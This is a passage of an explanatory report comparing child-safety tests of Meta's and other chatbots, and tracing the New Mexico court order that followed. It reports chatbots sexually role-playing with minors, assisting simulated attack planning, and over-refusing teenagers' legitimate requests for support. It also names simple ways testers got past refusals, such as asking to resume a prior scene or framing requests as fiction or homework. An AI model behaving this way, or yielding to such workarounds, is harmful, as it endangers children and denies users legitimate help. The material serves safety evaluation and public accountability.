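
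## How do other child-safety tests of chatbots compare?

Journalists and campaign groups have tested Meta's public chatbots, so their results show what users could encounter. They have also explained more about their methods than is known about Meta's. But few of them tested for child sexual exploitation, and those that did published examples rather than a failure rate for it.

### The Wall Street Journal's conversations with Meta AI

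The Wall Street Journal began testing in January 2025 and held hundreds of conversations over several months with Meta AI and with user-made AI characters. Some testers used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and some began by telling the chatbot their age and school grade. Others posed as adults and talked to characters presented as minors. These are two of the three kinds of scenario that Meta's "child sexual exploitation" label could cover. The article describes no tests of the third, in which someone asks for help abusing a real child.

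Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with the 13-year-olds' accounts. It often refused at first or steered the conversation towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene, which a teenager could easily think to do. Some characters presented as minors also took part in romantic or sexual role-play with adults.

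The Journal didn't publish a failure rate or a scoring method.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but it changed its products before the article came out. It made a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. Some characters that had described themselves as minors began calling themselves "ageless", though not always. In the last days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play with users who said they were underage.

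The new protection apparently depended on the age on the account, so a user who typed "I'm 13" might not get it. If Meta's testers used adult accounts and claimed in chat to be children, they could have recorded failures that a child whose account showed their real age would not have encountered. But many children give a false age when they sign up, and they would have been in the same position as the testers.

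In a 2023 competition at Defcon, a hacker conference, participants tried to make companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals. People familiar with the episode told the Journal that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and that Meta then allowed explicit content in romantic role-play. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. If the account is right, some of what the testers found in 2025 resulted from a decision to loosen the rules, and Meta already knew how to make a stricter chatbot.

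The article also led the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and officials from 27 other states to ask Meta on 27 May 2025 whether under-18s could still use its chatbots for sexual or romantic role-play. They wanted answers by 10 June, four days after the date on the June 2025 report. No evidence connects their questions to the report, but Meta had a pressing reason that week to know how its chatbots behaved with minors.

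### Common Sense Media's tests and retest

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, published a risk assessment of Meta's chatbots on 28 August 2025. Its testers used accounts with teenagers' ages (14 in the published examples) on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. They followed a standard test plan covering sensitive subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, hate and sex, and talked to both the assistant and AI characters.

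Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* found that the system was "much better" at filtering sexual content for teenagers than before Meta's fixes, but that it didn't always block explicit role-play. The system also failed to recognise a tester's description of grooming by a teacher, which contained few of the explicit words that usually trigger a filter. A safe reply would have told the tester to talk to a trusted adult.

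Overlooking abuse might not count as a failure under Llama Guard's definition of child sexual exploitation, since a chatbot can do so without depicting, encouraging or excusing the abuse. A chatbot could therefore have a low failure rate in this category and still be of no use to a child who is being groomed.

Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told Senator Hawley's subcommittee that only about 1 in 5 conversations with clear self-harm or suicide content led to an appropriate crisis response. That is a failure rate of about 80%, compared with 54.8% in Meta's "suicide and self harm" category. The released product was not necessarily worse than the one Meta tested, because Common Sense Media counted missing help as a failure and Meta's testers may not have. It is also unclear how many conversations the 1-in-5 figure is based on.

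Meta AI also refused legitimate requests for help from teenagers. Testers who asked for advice about friendships or emotional support often got a reply like "Sorry, I can't help".

Common Sense Media (2025) published its results along with a petition asking Meta to keep children off its AI companions. As an advocate, it had an interest in publishing the worst conversations. However, The Washington Post reviewed the testing and, according to Torney, independently confirmed many of the results.

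Torney said that his organisation had sent Meta the findings two business days before publication and had heard only from the company's crisis communications team. Other AI companies usually responded through their safety staff. Meta has repeatedly said that it fixed the problems. On 12 September, two weeks after Meta announced stricter rules for teenagers, the testers could still get harmful replies, including some about eating disorders.

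The Journal, citing employees and internal documents, reported that Zuckerberg had approved barring registered teenagers from user-made AI characters in late 2024. But Common Sense Media's assessment found in August 2025 that teenagers could talk to characters made by Meta and by users.

### A later test, on violence

No 2026 retest of Meta's chatbots for sexual content has turned up. This may be partly because Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026, so testers using a teenager's account could test only the assistant.

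The closest thing to a retest covered violence. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test Meta AI and nine other chatbots on 18 scenarios. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they used one account in the US and one in Ireland and collected more than 700 responses.

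Meta AI assisted the would-be attacker in 97% of its responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only Perplexity did worse, at 100%. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, actively discouraged the user in 76% of responses. If the researchers divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, and about two of Meta AI's did not assist the user.

Unlike most of the figures in this field, these can be used to rank Meta against its competitors, because all ten chatbots faced the same scenarios and scoring. But the ranking applies only to this kind of request. The researchers planted clues to the user's intentions, such as racist remarks, then asked for information such as school layouts and where to buy weapons. Plenty of people ask for a map of a school for ordinary reasons, so a chatbot that considered each question separately, instead of connecting it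 to the earlier clues, would fail nearly every time. Meta AI's 97% may therefore reflect a failure to make that connection more than a willingness to answer openly violent requests.

Meta's product failed 63.6% of the June 2025 tests in the category that also included violent crime. Half a year later, a released Meta chatbot still performed very badly on one aspect of violent crime.

### Cannes, Meta's tests of its rivals

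Meta has run tests of this kind on other companies' chatbots. In a project Meta called Cannes, which Wired revealed in June 2026, hundreds of workers for the contractor Covalen posed as minors on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They created accounts with under-18 birthdates, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active on 21 April 2026.

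Wired saw one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. According to Constantin, hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 (about 6%) were about sex or romance. Many were written in the voice of a child in crisis. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reports that the images included pills, knives and medical pictures.

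Cannes gives some idea of how Meta may have produced the June 2025 report. The project was large enough that chance would have little effect on any failure rate, and its contractors recorded prompts and replies in a form suited to grading each reply separately. If the June testers worked the same way, the 66.8% could be a share of hundreds or thousands of single replies to prepared prompts. But nobody has shown that the same people or methods were involved, and a company may well test its own product differently, since it can switch off filters and doesn't need fake accounts.

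The documents Wired reviewed don't show what Meta did with the rival chatbots' replies, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, and no failure rates for the three rivals have become public. An internal Covalen document quoted by Ticong said the work produced "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance". "Model comparison" could mean that Meta put the same prompts to its own chatbots. In that case Meta would have failure rates for several companies' products on identical tests, which the public lacks. It could also mean that Meta only compared the rivals with one another.

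Meta might have used the replies to write its own rules. The subjects in the spreadsheet include suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and romance. At the end of August 2025, the month the big round finished, Meta told its chatbots to avoid the same four subjects with teenagers. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but these are obvious subjects for any company worried about teenagers.

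Meta defended the project as "responsible, industry-standard practice" and denied using the replies to train its models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, looked at sample prompts and thought that a large, months-long effort with dummy accounts posing as children fell outside the usual standard. Fake children's accounts are fairly common in this field, since the Journal, Common Sense Media and CCDH all used them. Cannes is more unusual for its size and because a competitor was secretly behind it.

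The companies didn't know their chatbots were being tested. Character.AI told Wired that the tests broke its terms of service, OpenAI said it was looking into them, and Google said it had not approved them but couldn't tell whether they broke its terms. Ticong notes that OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing and trying to bypass its safeguards. Such terms may be reasonable when applied to competitors, but enforcing them strictly would also stop journalists and charities from checking whether a chatbot is safe for children.

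Some former contractors also worried that sexual prompts involving minors could lead a chatbot to produce legally sensitive material, which the contractors would then be storing. The same legal risk discourages many testers in the United States.

In April 2025, Meta's spokesman dismissed the Journal's test conversations as "hypothetical". By that August, the company had paid for tens of thousands of scripted prompts, many in the voices of invented children, so it evidently thought such tests could reveal something useful.

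### Asking plainly and trying to break the rules

An ordinary policy test checks whether a chatbot follows its rules when a user asks fairly directly for something forbidden, which is closer to what a curious teenager might do in a minute or two. In a deliberately hostile test, the tester disguises the request, argues when the chatbot refuses or keeps trying, as a determined user might over an evening.

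Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2 December 2026) reports a CCDH test of ChatGPT, both with and without attempts to get round its safeguards. The researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, and sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs. They classified 41% of the replies as harmful. They then retried the prompts that had received harmless answers, using workarounds such as presenting the request as fiction or homework, and the share of harmful responses rose to 82%.

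About 49 of the 120 prompts (41%) produced a harmful reply at once. To reach 82% overall, the bypass attempts must have succeeded on about 49 of the remaining 71, or 69% by this report's calculation. The same test of one product can therefore accurately give a failure rate of 41% for direct requests, 69% for attempts to overcome a refusal, or 82% for both together. Meta's 66.8% could be any of these three kinds of rate.

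CCDH counted a reply as harmful if it contained information that could enable the behaviour, even if it also included a warning and a crisis helpline. That standard seems reasonable when the user is 13 and may ignore the warning and use the information, but a company's own policy might treat some of those replies as acceptable.

The same group had tested GPT-5 on the same subjects in 2025 and found harmful content in 53% of responses, according to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026). The fall from 53% to 41% may not reflect progress. The researchers may have changed the prompts, and if both tests used 120 prompts, a difference of that size could just barely be due to chance.

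Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute came closer to measuring a change by testing ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The launch added protections for accounts that belong or seem to belong to teenagers. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. *Youth AI Safety Institute's ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but, after the launch, missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. It also found that some protections had become worse. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, although its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates.

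Two of its other findings suggest that tests with invented teenagers can mislead. Parents' accounts received no alerts about explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a tester with a new account may miss a safeguard that a long-standing user would trigger. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. As with Meta AI in 2025, the result depended on whether the tester gave a child's age at registration or only in the conversation.

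Results also depend on the length of the conversation. In a November 2025 assessment that covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often handled clear mental health prompts well in brief exchanges but did much worse in long conversations. An ordinary test with one message per scenario would have missed most of that decline.

### What the developers publish

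AI companies report some of their own safety results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI uses a standard set of tests for forbidden content and a harder "challenge" set, which it created to measure further progress. Software scores the replies. One measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contained nothing unsafe, and the remainder is the failure rate.

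OpenAI's study of simulated deployment reported failure rates of 0.9% to 8.7% for four versions of GPT-5 on difficult tests for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's later overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less specific about children. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, the model responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, and applies the limits for under-18s more consistently. It does not report how often the model still fails.

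Anthropic has covered child safety in a separate section of a system card, apart from its tests of single harmful requests and longer conversations. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, it acknowledged "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". It had largely fixed the problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation on Anthropic's own website, so a business that used the model without those instructions would not have benefited. Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Those results cover harmful requests in general, so they don't show whether child safety became worse.

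*Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), an outside assessment by Common Sense Media, rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk". Both seemed to be the adult product with some safety features added.

Meta now publishes safety reports too, but its only known separate failure rate for child sexual exploitation is the one that New Mexico's expert showed the jury. That rate, which Meta did not choose to release, is the most specific child-safety figure known for any of its chatbots.

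### The figures side by side

Only Meta's and OpenAI's rows in the table cover sexual content involving minors. Meta's product may have been many times worse, but that can't be concluded from the percentages because each company chose its own difficult cases and applied its own rules. The other rows cover different subjects and count different things as failures, so the table can't be used as a ranking.

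| Test | Who posed as whom | Size | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's June 2025 report | Not public | Not public | Failing a "child sexual exploitation" test | 66.8% |
| Common Sense Media on Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Testers as teenagers | Unclear | No appropriate crisis response to self-harm or suicide | About 80% |
| CCDH and CNN on Meta AI, 2025 | Researchers as 13-year-old boys | More than 700 responses from ten chatbots | Helping to plan violence | 97% |
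| CCDH on ChatGPT, 2026 | Researchers as 13-year-olds | 120 prompts | Harmful reply about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs | 41% at first, 82% after bypass attempts |
| Youth AI Safety Institute on ChatGPT for Teens, 2026 | Testers as teenagers | More than 4,000 prompts on all subjects | Missing a warranted crisis referral | More than 25% |
| OpenAI on four versions of GPT-5 | No impersonation reported | Not stated for this category | Forbidden sexual content involving minors | 0.9% to 8.7% |

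## What did Meta change, and what did the court order?

Meta has changed its rules on teenagers and chatbots several times since the June 2025 report, but it has not publicly attributed any of them to the report. The only decision it has credited to the tests is not launching the product. In August 2026 Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with under-18s in New Mexico, but he relied on other evidence.

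### Safeguards since August 2025

Meta's main changes for minors were:

- Late August and September 2025: Meta introduced its stricter rules on romance, self-harm, suicide and eating disorders in chats with teenagers.
- 17 October 2025: Meta promised parents a switch to turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters.
- 23 January 2026: Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on all its apps worldwide, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026). The assistant, Meta AI, stayed available to them.
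- July 2026: Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest* (2026). It had introduced similar alerts for repeated searches about suicide and self-harm in February, as Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts* mentions.
- August 2026: Meta stopped everyone from creating or editing AI characters but left existing ones running.
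- October 2026: Meta added parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*. They can also restrict their teenagers' use of the app, and the tools are available worldwide (MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026)).

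Meta doesn't seem to have replaced the AI characters for teenagers. It said in January that it was building a new version for them, but there was no sign of a launch by early December. The promised switch for parents depends on that version, because the updated post by Mosseri and Wang says the controls will apply to the new characters. Parents waiting for the switch got a complete block instead, which probably protects more teenagers because no parent has to turn it on.

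Adults kept their access, as Oreskovic noted, so a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult can still use the characters.

The supervision tools do less, because a parent who sees a list of topics might learn that a child asked about relationships, but not that the chatbot flirted in reply.

### Did the June 2025 report lead to any of these changes?

Meta introduced the August 2025 rules twelve weeks after the date on the report, but only two weeks after Reuters revealed the Content Risk Standards. If the test results had prompted the new rules, Meta could have introduced them in June or July. It may have started work then and needed the summer to finish, but it said publicly that the permissive passages had been a mistake.

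Meta spokeswoman Sophie Vogel explained the January pause by saying the company wanted to avoid building parental controls twice, according to LatestLY's *Meta to Temporarily Pause AI Character Access for Teens*. That explains why Meta didn't add controls to the old characters, but not why teenagers had to lose access while they waited for the new ones.

The trial may have been another reason for the pause, since it was days away and Meta had tried to keep chatbots out of it. Meta presumably knew by then that New Mexico's lawyers had the June 2025 report. The report could have contributed indirectly, by making it awkward for Meta to keep offering the characters to teenagers during the trial. This is a guess from the timing, and no known document or witness supports it.

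### Did the testing work?

Stone's view that the tests had served their purpose is compatible with McCoy's view that such tests should be done before release. The two men disagreed about whether Meta had done that.

If Stone is right about the launch, the testing worked for that product, because Meta found a serious problem and no child outside its tests encountered it. A high failure rate would then be a poor reason to criticise Meta, since a firm that tested less thoroughly might have found nothing and launched the product.

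However, one withheld product is little evidence of how Meta decides what to release. A company that cancels a product with a 66.8% failure rate might still launch one with a 30% rate, and Meta has not published the highest rate it would accept in any of the three categories.

A company that finds a serious weakness in one chatbot should also check its others. Meta may have done so privately, but it showed little public sign of it that summer. Its rulebook allowed "sensual" conversations with children until Reuters asked about the passages, and Common Sense Media's testers still got harmful replies from the released chatbots in September.

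McCoy's criticism is more persuasive about those released chatbots. AI Studio had been open to the public for ten months by June 2025, and Meta has not published failure rates from any pre-launch test of it. The June 2025 report supports his criticism only if Meta released the product it tested.

### The verdict of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 the jury found Meta liable under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. It counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty for each:

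75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

Each violation represents one affected user under 18, and the jury's figure is a little over a third of the state's estimate of 208,700 teenage users.

The verdict doesn't separate the chatbot evidence from the other evidence. A teenager who would have avoided Instagram counts as one violation, whether the reason was predatory adults or a chatbot. The jurors could therefore have reached 75,000 violations whether they found the failure rates decisive or ignored them.

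The number also doesn't measure how dangerous the platforms are, because the counts depend heavily on what each jury had to count. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in the separate privacy case, another New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the same law 43,899,720 times. At $5,000 each, the violations came to about $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion.

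Torrez called the March verdict a "historic victory". Meta replied that it was open about the difficulty of "identifying and removing bad actors or harmful content" (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). That defence is reasonable for a platform where strangers post things, but it doesn't work well for chatbots, because there is no bad actor to remove when Meta's own chatbot flirts with a child.

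### Levine's testimony

On the nuisance claim, Biedscheid relied on Brian Levine's testimony for the danger from chatbots. Paragraph 33 of the judgment of 6 August 2026 summarises what Levine said about their sexualised misuse in one sentence, with no failure rate or example. The sentence cites about eight pages of transcript from 7 May.

Levine spent much of that day on other subjects. Hughes (2026), in *Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM*, reports that Levine advised checking users' ages, blocking nude images and banning adults after a single act of child sexual exploitation, but reports nothing about chatbots. Levine also wanted an independent monitor to oversee Meta. The judge adopted the one-strike ban and a restriction on nude images but rejected the monitor.

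Levine also argued that a court order would make Meta keep its recent safety improvements, which it could otherwise withdraw whenever it liked. This argument applies well to chatbots, because Meta introduced the January pause voluntarily and can end it.

Biedscheid did not explain why he used Levine's evidence rather than McCoy's on this subject. Nuisance law may be part of the reason, because New Mexico's First Judicial District Court could order remedies only for harms that were ongoing or highly probable. A year-old test of a product that Meta says it never launched is weak evidence of either, while testimony about the chatbots people were using is more directly relevant.

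### The judge's reasoning about chatbots

Paragraphs 157 to 159 contain the entire chatbot order and the reasons for it. Biedscheid contrasted Meta's surprise at how people used its chatbots with the time Meta had spent, in both phases, showing how often adolescents get around age checks and other safety tools.

He thought Meta should have anticipated that if teenagers lie about their age to get an account, some will also try to make a chatbot say things it shouldn't. He called harmful use, whether malicious or mischievous, "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

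This reasoning also weakens Meta's objection that adversarial tests are hypothetical. In Biedscheid's view, a company has to plan for users who behave like the testers, even if most users don't.

### What the order requires

Meta must "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

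The first part of the order covers conversations in which the user is a child. The second covers adults who role-play with a character presented as a child, and probably adults who ask for help with abusing a real child. The order therefore probably covers all three kinds of scenario that "child sexual exploitation" could describe. It contains nothing about suicide, violence or hate, so it leaves out much of what the other two failure rates measured.

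Much of what the order requires was already Meta's policy under its autumn 2025 guidelines. Meta can relax those guidelines, but if it breaks the order, the state can go back to court.

The wording leaves several problems.

The word "discuss" in the order is so broad that, read literally, it would stop an adult student in Albuquerque from asking Meta AI about *Romeo and Juliet*, because Juliet is 13. It could also stop a parent from asking how to recognise grooming, or a survivor from describing what happened to her. Meta's guidelines allow educational discussion of abuse, and a court would probably read the order the same way. But a cautious company might make its chatbots refuse all such questions, including those from people who need help.

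It is also unclear whether the order covers Meta AI in WhatsApp. Paragraph 159 refers to Meta's chatbots in general, but paragraph 148 says the court's orders apply to Facebook and Instagram and not to WhatsApp. The judge excluded WhatsApp because it doesn't recommend strangers or harmful content to teenagers, and because he valued its encryption. Neither reason has much to do with a chatbot that a teenager can open in the app. The order doesn't mention the separate Meta AI app.

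Meta also has to know which users are under 18 and which are in New Mexico. Location is easier to determine. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, suggested checking users' internet addresses, which he said works "reasonably well enough" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

Under the order, Meta must treat users as under 18 if it believes they are, unless they prove otherwise. It must also look for users who admit to a different age in their profiles, images, posts or comments. That list doesn't include chatbot conversations, though a child with an adult account may well tell a chatbot her real age. This omission could matter a good deal, because outside tests in 2025 and 2026 found that companies' protections often depended on the age on the account.

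### How would anyone check?

The order doesn't specify whether one romantic reply to a 16-year-old in Santa Fe would violate it, or how many would. The word "prevent" seems to allow none, though no chatbot maker can promise that a determined user will never get a forbidden reply.

The judge did set a numerical target elsewhere, requiring Meta to report how well it detects new child sexual abuse material and to improve its detection rate by at least 5% by the end of the five-year abatement period. He could have treated chatbots similarly, for example by requiring Meta to run a fixed set of tests twice a year and publish the failure rate. Meta could train its chatbots to pass those tests, but they would give the state something to measure.

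Biedscheid rejected the state's request for a child safety monitor because he found the proposed standards vague. He wanted "objective, identifiable requirements" that the state could enforce in court. The chatbot order is less objective than he seems to have intended. New Mexico could test the chatbots itself, and the judgment lets its Department of Justice delegate the work to outside experts. But the judgment doesn't require Meta to repeat the June 2025 tests or publish their results.

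Another paragraph, which might affect the January pause, bars Meta from withdrawing or weakening the "minimum standards of protection" for adolescents during the abatement period without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. The judge was writing about improvements Meta had made during the lawsuit, and the pause was one such change. New Mexico could argue that Meta needs permission to bring AI characters back for teenagers there. Meta could reply that the paragraph is in a section about Teen Accounts and contact with adults, or that a safer new version wouldn't weaken the protections.

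### The money, and the rest of the country

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems. This brought the total for the case to $942 million, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a case briefing on the New Mexico legislature's website.

The chatbot order applies only within the state. On 26 August, Meta announced a settlement of about $18 billion with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The terms Meta (2026) lists include daily time limits, a night-time block and an independent auditor, but no rule about chatbots. New Mexico and Florida are the only states outside the agreement (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*).

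Torrez said he had hoped the settlement would include New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). He was also drafting a state law on chatbots and children. He still has a reason to want that law, because the court order binds only Meta and expires after five years.

A teenager in Texas therefore relies on Meta's own policies, but she may get the same chatbot as a teenager in New Mexico because Meta's rules and the January pause apply much more widely than the order.

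### The appeal and the first compliance report

Meta said in August that it would appeal, as Huamani and Schuettler reported. It had already promised to appeal the March verdict. No filed appeal or stay (a court order suspending the judgment) had been found by early December 2026, though one may exist.

An appeal could test whether the chatbot order is lawful. Biedscheid refused to restrict infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. He discussed neither in the three paragraphs on chatbots. Section 230 seems a weak defence here because Meta's chatbots write their own replies. A free speech argument may be stronger, particularly against the ban on what adults can "discuss".

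The five-year abatement period began on 6 August, but it pauses during any appeal if Meta pays a supersedeas bond, which guarantees that the winner can collect the money if the appeal fails. The judgment doesn't specify whether Meta must keep obeying the order during the pause.

Meta must report in writing on its compliance with each measure by 30 June and 31 December every year during that period. The first report is due on 31 December 2026, so Meta is not late. It isn't clear whether the company has filed early. If an appeal has paused the period, Meta might argue that the deadline has moved too.

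The report has to go into the court file as well as to the state. It should describe what Meta has done about chatbots, but the order doesn't require it to include a failure rate.
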